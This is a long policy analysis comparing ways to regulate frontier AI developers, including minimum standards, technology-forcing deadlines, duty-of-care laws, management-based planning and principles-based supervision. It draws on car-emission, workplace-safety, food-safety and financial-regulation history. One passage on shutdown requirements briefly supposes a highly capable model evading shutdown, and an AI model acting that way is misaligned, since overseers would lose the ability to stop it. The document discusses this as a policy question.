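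Anthropic's lobbying in Congress gave critics a stronger example. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have displaced some state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation.

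Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the company's draft bill did not include everything it wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for.

In the five-firm example, a low minimum might require each firm to cut only one unit. If firms did no more than that, emissions would fall by five units, half as much as under the voluntary agreement. If passing this minimum into law also removed the threat of the tax, the public could end up worse off.

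Defenders of an enacted minimum can reply that the agreement may never form. If the chance that two firms come forward is below one half, a guaranteed five units of effort is better on average than a possible ten. And if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, a little effort from all five firms may prevent more harm than a lot of effort from two.

They can also reply that companies change their minds about which rules they will accept. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise its draft after safety advocates objected. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's outline let the government block any model that posed an "unacceptable risk", a much broader test than the draft's. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei had already argued for going beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California,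 New York and Illinois, and had proposed mandatory technical testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. These are still only proposals, and a company risks little by supporting them while Congress is unlikely to pass them.

### Outdated rules and paper compliance

The worry about writing rules too early also applies to minimums. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei objected that the precise tests in SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would quickly become outdated.

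An early rule could also create the wrong incentive. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's first safety framework, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare it. If legislators had copied the framework into law in 2023, every developer would have had the same incentive. Williams and Freund expect today's frameworks to need changing too, and warn the industry against settling on one approach too early.

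Supporters of a minimum argue that legislators can require disclosure without specifying tests, as SB 53 does. Even that law needed a fixed threshold, since it covers models based on the computing power used to train them. Anthropic called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models, and asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

However, the more a rule leaves to developers, the more easily they can satisfy it on paper. Williams and Freund complain that under Anthropic's new voluntary policy, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, in effect "grading its own homework". A law that lets each developer write its own framework has a similar weakness unless someone else checks the developer's work.

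Even a duty to report incidents can fail without that check. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found signs of underreporting. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI thinks the underreporting may be partly because companies are unsure what the duty covers.

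Defenders take this as a reason to write clearer duties and add inspection. A statute can give outsiders the right to enter a company and read its records, which a pending bill cannot do. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. Much would still depend on who the inspectors answered to. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. But it would have let the laboratories pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

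## The case for standards set beyond current practice

A minimum based on existing practice brings laggards up to the leaders' level but requires nothing new of the leaders. Some reformers would instead decide how much protection the public needs, write it into law with a deadline, and leave companies to work out how to comply. Karnofsky is right that legislators find it much easier to require what an industry already does, but they have sometimes required more. In 1970 the United States Congress ordered cuts of about 90 percent in car exhaust emissions when nobody was sure how to achieve them.

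The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) counts a standard as technology-forcing only if it leaves the choice of technology open and someone has already shown, in an experiment or pilot project, that a suitable technology could work.

### The 1970 vehicle standards

Until then, regulators had mostly waited for inventors to produce a device before requiring one. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles county supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers advised that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. Independent companies later developed four devices for California, but the carmakers used none of them. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), many of the developers then left the field, saying the state's process was too unreliable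 to justify the investment.

In 1961 the carmakers voluntarily began fitting a valve to all cars sold in California to reduce fumes escaping from the crankcase, but they did little to develop other controls. The federal government accused them of colluding to keep cleaner technology off the market. Vinsel notes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that from 1969 a consent decree barred them from sharing research on emission controls. This history raises a problem for Maxwell and colleagues' suggestion that regulators let firms coordinate their voluntary cuts, because firms could also use that coordination to delay cuts.

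Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments, accepted that the law might require industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) gives the law's limits and the dates they finally took effect.

| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Deadline after 1977 |
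|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981, at a weaker limit of 1.0 |

Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warned that the law could stop car production and do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

The act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if the carmakers could not meet them. The agency at first refused, and the companies went to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the agency. In April 1973 its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, gave the industry an extra year but set interim standards for 1975, as Time reported. Two years later the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975) announced that President Ford wanted to keep the existing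 standards from 1977 until 1981. Congress granted its own delays in 1977.

The interim standards were strict enough to change how carmakers controlled emissions. Carmakers had been adjusting engines to burn fuel more cleanly, which often reduced performance and fuel economy. In 1975 they turned to the catalytic converter, in which hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from the exhaust react with oxygen over small amounts of platinum and related metals. The share of new American cars with a catalyst rose from zero in 1974 to 81 percent in 1975.

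Lead in petrol ruins a catalyst, so the EPA had to issue a separate rule requiring filling stations to sell an unleaded grade. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. The three-way catalyst deals with all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine takes in very close to 14.7 parts of air by weight for each part of fuel. Carmakers therefore needed an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that continually adjusted the mixture. According to the National Research Council, three-way catalysts were generally introduced in 1981, when 69 percent of new cars had one, fuel injection, or both.

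The industry met the original act's hydrocarbon limit five years late and its carbon monoxide limit six years late, and it never had to meet the first limit for nitrogen oxides in that period. But the predicted ruin did not happen. The EPA estimated that achieving the 90 percent cut added about $746 to the cost of a car, and a study for the California Air Resources Board found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total new-car sales. Regulators kept tightening the limits, and Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970.

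### Whether the law caused the invention

Carmakers' record in the 1960s suggests that they probably would not have developed the catalyst without the standards. Patents provide a further check. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell found that firms filed 2,098 successful patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. These applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, began to fall in the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when they rose again.

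Lee and colleagues measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of emission control devices. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two most demanding laws. The relationship was weakly negative in 1978–81. They think this may reflect the delays that Congress granted in 1977, which would mean the delays reduced invention as well as air quality.

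The timing fits the claim that strict standards drove research, but the cost of a device is an imperfect measure of strictness because it also depends on what engineers have invented. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, found no significant relationship between costs and emission patents when they averaged over 1968 to 1998. They attributed this to the 1980s, when the rules did not get stricter, and noted that patenting was unusually high in the regulated years even after they allowed for other influences.

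Much of the early work came from outside the car companies. In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) used patents, technical papers and interviews to show that component suppliers were important innovators in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over the lead. Suppliers also matter politically, because a company that hopes to sell catalysts gains if the standard holds and so has good reason to contradict a carmaker that calls the standard impossible.

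### Why a firm may gain by failing

A firm has little reason to invest in meeting a technology-forcing standard if it expects the government to back down, a problem that ordinary minimum standards mostly avoid. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) models rules that require firms to invest heavily before the rules take effect. If the firms have not invested by then, enforcement can be very costly to society.

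Suppose each of several carmakers can meet a standard by spending 40 on research, and would lose 300 if the government stopped it from selling cars. Each should invest if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above about 13 percent. But if none of them is ready, stopping all sales would cost the public 1,000, while another year of pollution would cost only 50, so the government will grant an extension. Carmakers that expect this can save their 40 and present their lack of progress as proof that the standard is impossible to meet.

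A smaller penalty may therefore work better than a ruinous one. A charge of 60 for each firm that misses the deadline would make research worthwhile, and the government could collect it without closing any factories. An interim standard has a similar advantage, because firms can meet it and officials can enforce it without stopping production. This made Ruckelshaus's extension less of a retreat than it looked.

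A rival that complies can also make the larger sanction believable. If one big carmaker is ready, customers can buy from it, and barring the others might cost the public only 30. That carmaker would also win its rivals' customers, which gives each firm a reason to comply even if the others hold out. In *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, the consumer advocate Nader says that Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, had already met the 1975 standards in EPA tests. Their success undermined Detroit's claim that nobody could comply, but the two companies were too small to replace Detroit's output if the government had stopped it.

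Firms sometimes want to show a regulator that they can meet a strict standard. The economist Puller models an industry in which a few large firms innovate to influence the standard a regulator will set. A firm with good technology may want a strict rule that its rivals will find expensive to meet, much as DuPont benefited from limits on ozone-depleting refrigerants.

The appeals court in 1973 saw the same imbalance as in the example and worried that wrongly refusing an extension could do more harm than wrongly granting one. Carmakers also seem to have differed in how seriously they took the deadline. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, but Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, suggest that Chrysler may not have, because it doubted that regulators would enforce the act. Hudson reproduces a summary of their argument in *Regulator credibility*.

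### Airbags and electric cars

The same carmakers faced a second technology-forcing rule at about the same time. In 1970 the federal road safety agency ordered them to protect front-seat occupants automatically in a crash by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors ordered sensors for 100,000 cars but sold only about 10,000 with airbags between 1974 and 1976. The agency repeatedly changed course, and it accepted an alternative device that kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled their seat belts.

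Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that airbags took nearly 20 years to become compulsory because of politics and the way the agency implemented the rule, not because airbags were more complex or costly than catalysts. In earlier work they stressed who could grant a delay. The safety agency could postpone its own rule, but the EPA could grant only a one-year delay without an act of Congress. To delay the EPA's rule any longer, carmakers therefore had to persuade Congress instead of one agency.

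Lee, Hounshell and Veloso are not fully convinced. They object that putting a first version on sale does not show that a technology is ready, and that the comparison leaves out the work suppliers and carmakers had to do together. Their own figures suggest that the safety rules encouraged airbag patents, even though cars with airbags took much longer to appear, so a standard can evidently stimulate research without getting the product to the public on time.

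California's zero-emission vehicle mandate had a similarly mixed result. In 1990 the state required large carmakers to sell a growing share of cars with no exhaust emissions, and in 1996 it relaxed the schedule before the first cars were due. Catalysts could be added to an ordinary petrol car, but an electric car needed a different way of storing energy and driving the wheels. Lee and colleagues say the state of the technology limited the mandate's progress, and that the state repeatedly revised the mandate to suit what carmakers could do. They also credit it with encouraging the development of electric cars and very low-emission hybrids.

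The mandate may have required too much too soon, or the carmakers may have guessed that the state would back down. These explanations are hard to separate, because a firm that expects a reprieve will also make slow technical progress. The state's air regulator could revise the mandate on its own, as the safety agency could with airbags, so carmakers had a good reason to keep asking for changes.

### Invention before and after sulphur rules

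Power stations can remove sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, by passing their exhaust gas through a scrubber, usually a spray of water and limestone. London power stations had scrubbers from 1926, but American utilities did not adopt them commercially until around 1970. The federal government had funded research since 1955, but Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that inventors filed no more than four American patents a year on sulphur control before the late 1960s. After Congress required national air standards in 1970, they never filed fewer than 76 a year.

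Stricter rules also influenced what inventors worked on. A 1979 standard required new power stations to remove between 70 and 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit. Washing coal before burning it removes less than 30 percent, too little on its own to meet the standard, and patents for that method fell abruptly. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas, improved as utilities learned to run them. By 1989 the best removed 95 percent, and over about 20 years the capital cost of a standard system halved.

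Patents also peaked in 1988, a year after the Senate's most serious failed attempt to tighten the law. Experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors had been anticipating new rules. Government actions, including that failed bill, accounted for 64 percent of the year-to-year variation in a statistical test on the more carefully selected of two sets of patents. In the broader set, they accounted for 39 percent, and public research spending for only 4 percent. The 64 percent figure needs some caution because the researchers had to judge how long inventors were likely to respond to each event.

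The 1988 peak in patents does not clearly support leaving a threat unresolved, because the inventors included equipment makers who expected to sell scrubbers once a law passed. A utility hoping to avoid the law would have had to cut its own emissions, and patents do not show whether any did. Anticipation of a law can therefore produce invention even if no company acts to forestall it.

Taylor and colleagues consider whether a government could encourage invention cheaply through "deliberate uncertainty", which means keeping bills under discussion without passing them. They doubt this would work for long before someone called the government's bluff. When Congress finally acted in 1990, it let utilities trade emission permits, and many met the limits by burning low-sulphur coal. The market for the cheaper dry scrubbers that inventors had developed in the 1980s stopped growing. Taylor and colleagues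 prefer binding standards that regulators revise perhaps every five years, so that firms always expect the next one to be stricter.

That schedule has a drawback, since a firm may hide what it can do if showing it would bring a tougher rule. Strict standards can also keep whatever they exempt in use for longer. The 1979 rule applied only to new and substantially modified plants, so utilities had a reason to keep old ones running.

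### What the successful cases had in common

Car regulators could use a fixed driving test to measure whether a car stayed below the emissions limit. Today's regulators also test cars already on the road and can order recalls. Engineers had several plausible ways to meet the limit. Honda redesigned the engine, Chrysler tried burning a leaner fuel mixture, and Ford and General Motors built different kinds of catalytic converter. The sanction was less certain, but it was strong enough that most large carmakers prepared for it.

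In *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, McGarity (1994) describes cases in which regulators banned a product before a good replacement existed. When the EPA and other parties agreed to phase out the fire ant poison mirex over two years, the only registered alternative was also facing a ban. Four companies applied to register substitutes within that time. The EPA's attempt to ban most uses of asbestos failed because a court held that the agency had not first shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

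McGarity thinks technology forcing works best against a single substance or activity, and is dangerous where society would suffer badly if nobody found a replacement. Congress and the EPA were unwilling to ban the internal combustion engine for that reason. McGarity also warns that regulators find it easier to extend a deadline than to shorten one.

### AI standards that no developer yet meets

Proposals for AI meet these conditions unevenly. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A law could make that duty measurable, for instance by requiring a developer to stop every copy it runs within ten minutes, and inspectors could check compliance by timing a drill. Developers could probably meet such a rule with ordinary engineering, so it would force little invention. A more ambitious standard would require them to show that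 a highly capable model could not evade a shutdown. That would address a graver danger, but it is much less clear what test a model would have to pass.

Security standards are a closer match for the 1970 act. In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection for the files that contain a trained model. The highest is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and RAND judged that it was not yet achievable. Engineers can make progress in several ways, such as isolating computers from outside networks and building more secure chips. Like catalyst makers in the car industry, suppliers of this equipment could tell legislators when a developer exaggerates the difficulty.

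Measuring success would be harder than testing a car's exhaust for nitrogen oxides, because a hostile intelligence service can change its tactics in response to better defenses. Regulators might have to rely on simulated attacks, or require particular safeguards and accept the risk that these will become outdated.

Amodei's proposal to let the government block a release or a training run would provide a sanction. It might be easier to use against an AI developer than against a carmaker, because the developer could keep selling its existing models while it worked on the problem. The public would lose an improvement rather than a product it already depended on. But officials who feared falling behind another country might find even a short delay unacceptable. A later government could also abandon the standard, as the US government did with vehicle rules in 2025 and 2026.

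Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause shows that companies face a similar temptation with rules they write for themselves. A legal deadline would at least bind its American rivals too. But if no company had adequate security by the deadline, the government would have to choose between halting the whole industry's next models and letting companies build models they could not protect.

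Legislators could make that choice less stark by settling the terms of any extension in advance. The law could limit an extension to a year, require a further act of Congress for anything longer, and set an interim security level that every developer had to reach. Detroit's 1975 cars had catalysts because the extension Ruckelshaus granted came with an interim standard.

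## The case for general duties and principles

A technology-forcing standard depends on legislators guessing well about what engineers can achieve by the deadline. A general duty avoids that guess by setting the required level of safety only in broad terms such as "reasonable care", which courts or inspectors interpret in each case. The duty binds a company from the day it takes effect, and courts or inspectors can require more under the same terms as knowledge improves. Supporters hope this gives companies an obligation now while keeping some of the pressure of an unresolved threat, because even a careful company may learn later that it should have done more.

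### Britain's "reasonably practicable" test

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and gives them a similar duty towards members of the public whom their work might endanger. The Court of Appeal had interpreted the phrase in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after a rock fall killed a miner. It held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes the judgment in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that the mine owner had to prove the disproportion.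 Employers prosecuted under the 1974 act carry the same burden.

Suppose the eight-week biological weapons test would cost a developer $20 million, and a catastrophe would cost the public $10 billion. If the test cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000, it is worth $10 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to run the test. If the test cuts the chance by only one in 100,000, it costs 200 times what it is worth, and the developer could skip it. If a rival then found a way to run the test for $200,000, every developer might have to run it, without any new legislation.

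The duty is therefore only as clear as the estimate of risk behind it, and for frontier AI that estimate is disputed. The legal test is also somewhat vague. HSE (2025) says the disproportion must always be "gross" but does not define the word. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a safety trade magazine, notes that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and came 25 years before the act. HSE defends the wording as flexible, and notes that some other European countries write absolute duties into law but let their courts apply them flexibly.

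About 650 employees died in workplace accidents in 1974. HSE (2026) counted 126 workers killed in 2025/26, a provisional figure that also includes the self-employed. But over the same period Britain closed its deep coal mines and lost much of its heavy industry, and office work is less dangerous than mining, so the act does not explain the whole fall. There is also no similar country without the act to compare with Britain. HSE's *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25 (RIDDOR)* reports that the death rate has been broadly flat for about a decade, excluding the pandemic years, so a duty that can become stricter as knowledge grows evidently does not guarantee steady improvement.

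### What an American regulator has to prove

In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses the clause mainly where it has no specific standard. The agency bears the burden of proving that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

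In February 2010 the killer whale Tilikum killed trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld in Orlando. OSHA had no standard for work with killer whales, so it relied on the general duty clause. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's citation 2–1. The majority treated SeaWorld's own precautions and incident reports as evidence that the company recognised the danger. It accepted that barriers and minimum distances were feasible, partly because SeaWorld already used them with Tilikum. The fine for this violation was only $7,000, but SeaWorld could no longer stage shows with trainers in close contact with the whales. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the agency could not sensibly distinguish such contact from tackling in football.

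Under a similar clause for AI, a regulator could easily prove that the hazard was recognized, because the major developers' published frameworks already name biological weapons as a danger. Proving feasibility would be harder, because the regulator would have to show that the eight-week test would materially reduce the risk, and a developer could reply that no one yet knows how well such tests predict misuse. The SeaWorld case also suggests that if a company's own precautions and incident records can help convict it, its lawyers may advise it to write less down.

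### Making firms write their own plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) define *management-based regulation* as law that requires firms to study the risks of their own operations and plan how to control them, without specifying the technology or the result. They think it suits industries where a regulator cannot easily measure the harm, and where firms differ too much or change too fast for one set of prescribed measures. Frontier AI is such an industry, since nobody can directly measure how much a safeguard has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

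American meat and poultry plants have worked under such a system since the late 1990s. Each plant must write a plan that lists the hazards at each stage of processing, the points where the plant can control them, a limit for each point, and what the plant will do if it exceeds a limit. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture can read the plan and the records, but the plant does not need their approval before it starts.

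A law can compel firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to make them. In one survey, about 80 percent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found while planning, which makes sense if those projects saved money. If a safety measure brings a firm no profit, the law has to make the firm carry it out as well as plan it.

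That can discourage firms from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it, so planning has an expected value of $100,000. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a $2 million improvement that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the firm pay for, the firm expects to lose $100,000. If planning itself costs $50,000, the firm will do it only to avoid an expected penalty of more than $150,000. Anthropic's first framework gave the company a similar reason not to declare that a model had crossed a costly threshold.

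A firm may also leave out of its plan any hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own. Its expertise may be most useful for these hazards. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 the firm's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

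The food rules may still have worked. After they took effect, salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. In Massachusetts, toxic emissions fell by 87 percent between 1990 and 1999, but many nearby states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides stronger evidence, using data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and Bennear compared changes at plants covered by the laws with changes at plants elsewhere. The covered plants cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. However, the states chose whether to legislate, so other differences between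 them may explain some of the result.

The advantage also faded after some years. One plausible reason is that companies found the easy savings in their first plans and had less to find in later ones. That would be a serious weakness in AI, where each new model can bring dangers that the last plan did not cover.

The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such methods deserve more use but are probably not reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

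### Principles in financial supervision

*Principles-based regulation* sets broad outcomes that firms and supervisors must interpret. Before the 2008 financial crisis, its best-known advocate was Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA had 11 general principles, such as treating customers fairly, although its rulebook was several thousand pages long.

Principles are valuable because they can cover conduct nobody foresaw. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes how five Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They broke no specific rule, because nobody had imagined the strategy. In 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit, relying only on its principles about due care and proper risk management. An AI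 regulator would often be in the same position, since developers regularly find abilities in their models that they did not plan.

The same freedom lets a regulator condemn conduct that it previously left alone. After firms had missold personal pensions for years, the FSA's predecessor ordered them to review their past sales. The firms complained that it was changing the rules retrospectively, but it had enough political support to insist. Black thinks a regulator with less support may hesitate to act, even against conduct that it could interpret as a breach of a principle.

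It is hard for a regulator to decide how strictly to enforce principles. Firms stop taking them seriously if it never punishes anyone, but if it punishes every wrong guess, firms demand detailed rules so that they know what is required. Uncertainty can also make firms cautious, and many buy similar compliance systems from the same consultants. Caution may be welcome in a developer of dangerous technology, but a firm that copies a consultant's template is not searching for better methods, which principles are supposed to encourage.

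Black also worries that principles turn compliance into a gamble. Because a firm has to judge what a principle requires, it may start to ask how likely the regulator is to disagree and what the consequences would be. Its decision then depends on the expected penalty, as it would under an ordinary rule. An open-ended duty therefore puts little pressure on a developer that expects no one to examine its decision about the eight-week test.

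The FSA's record before 2008 shows how weak that pressure can become. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman during the crisis, recalled political pressure to keep regulation "light touch". Supervisors checked that banks had suitable systems and reporting lines but rarely questioned their business strategies. The FSA believed its supervision of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in 2007, was "close and continuous", but in practice it was remote and irregular.

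Afterwards the FSA kept its principles but changed how it supervised. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 percent and began to interview candidates for influential posts at financial firms. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 candidates. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either, so the lesson seems to be more about supervision than about how requirements are worded.

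Britain has since returned to broad duties. In July 2023 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, began to apply the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and monitor the results their customers get, and their boards must review those results at least once a year. This gives supervisors evidence to examine without prescribing how each firm must behave. However, an AI developer cannot count the catastrophes it has prevented in the way that an insurer can count complaints and rejected claims.

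### A duty of care for AI developers

Legislators could simply require developers to take reasonable care. By June 2025, Colorado had enacted a duty of care for developers and users of some automated decision systems (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). SB 1047 would have applied a duty of reasonable care to catastrophic harms. Victims can often already sue a careless company, so a statute would add most by letting a public authority act before anyone is hurt.

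Without that power, enforcement would depend heavily on hindsight, and two developers that took the same risk could face very different consequences. If a developer skips the eight-week test and disaster follows, a jury may find it hard to believe that the danger was ever unclear, whereas perhaps nobody will examine the decision if nothing happens. The threat of damages also stops growing once they exceed a company's assets, so it is least effective against the worst disasters.

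A regulator could reduce the vagueness by approving some methods in advance. The FSA did this with "confirmed" industry guidance. A firm that followed the guidance could cite it in its defense, and the FSA would not penalize a firm merely for choosing another method. An AI regulator could endorse a particular test for biological weapons risk on the same terms and withdraw its endorsement once the test became outdated. Developers might treat the approved test as all they had to do, however, which would bring back the ceiling effect.

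The self-written frameworks that California and New York require are closer to management-based regulation. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe their safety work but not to prove that it succeeds. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach, with third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections. As a middle course, a law modeled on the food rules could require each developer to name its tests, state in advance which results would delay a release, and keep records that inspectors can read. The developer would still choose the tests, but could not comply just by stating good intentions.

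Someone would still have to judge whether the chosen tests were good enough, and a government agency might struggle to hire people who could. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government could take away the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

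This would bring more expertise into oversight than a government could probably assemble alone. But the government would still need to know whether each private regulator was succeeding, and for rare catastrophes it might have no evidence until one happened. Developers could also choose the most lenient regulator. Coglianese and Lazer see the same weakness in private auditors, who have a reason to please the clients who pay them. The government could assign a regulator to each developer and fund the regulators through an industry levy. That would stop developers from choosing lenient regulators, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark expect to improve regulators' methods.

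## Did environmental threats raise effort?

Leaving a regulatory threat open makes sense only if it leads firms to do more than they otherwise would. Most of the evidence comes from toxic chemicals in the United States, because a 1986 federal law required factories to report their releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can use it to follow thousands of plants from 1987 onwards, including their releases of chemicals that no rule limited. But the companies supply the figures themselves, and in GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), auditors working for Congress found it difficult to tell whether reported cuts in releases were real and permanent.

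### Conservation groups as a measure of threat

Maxwell and colleagues used the database to test their theory that firms cut pollution to deter a campaign for stricter rules. They studied 17 toxic chemicals across the American states from 1987 to 1992, and divided the amount released in each state by the value of goods shipped by the main industries responsible. They measured the threat by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents, since people who already belong to such groups can organise a campaign more easily. They also allowed for income, population, and each state's area of land and water.

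States with more members had lower release rates, by about 5 percent of the average for each additional member per thousand residents. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand, so doubling its membership would correspond to a cut of just over 11 percent. That is modest, given that release rates were falling by about 9 percent of the average every year regardless of membership.

The estimate also assumes that residents' education and voting affect pollution only through the threat of regulation, which is doubtful. Maxwell and colleagues needed this assumption because they used both to help predict each state's membership. A state with many graduates might also have newer factories, and its officials might enforce existing rules more strictly. Maxwell and colleagues count strict enforcement as part of the threat, but a firm that fears enforcement of an existing rule is not trying to forestall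 a new one.

Release rates fell in every state except Montana, possibly in response to a nationwide threat. Maxwell and colleagues think that publishing the database made campaigning easier and so increased the threat almost everywhere. But publication also alarmed investors. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton, who found that companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first published it. Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. There are also no figures from before 1987 to show whether releases were already falling. In any case, some of the pressure on companies came from an enacted law that required only disclosure.

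### The 33/50 programme

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It wanted releases to fall 33 percent from 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies that joined the 33/50 programme could set their own targets. The agency offered them favourable publicity and some technical help, and it could not penalise a company for staying out or missing its target.

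The EPA (1999) reported that 1,294 of 10,167 eligible companies joined the programme, including 64 percent of the roughly 500 largest polluters. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. By 1995, participants had cut their releases by 64 percent and other companies by 40 percent.

Participants, however, had a head start. The EPA's totals imply the following average cuts per year.

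| Period | Participants | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–90, before the programme | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 1990–95, during the programme | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| 1995–96, the year after | 10.4% | 11.0% |

Participants were already cutting releases about seven percentage points a year faster than non-participants before the programme began, and the gap narrowed to about six points while it ran. Both groups sped up, so either something else was reducing releases in both groups or the programme also influenced companies that had not joined.

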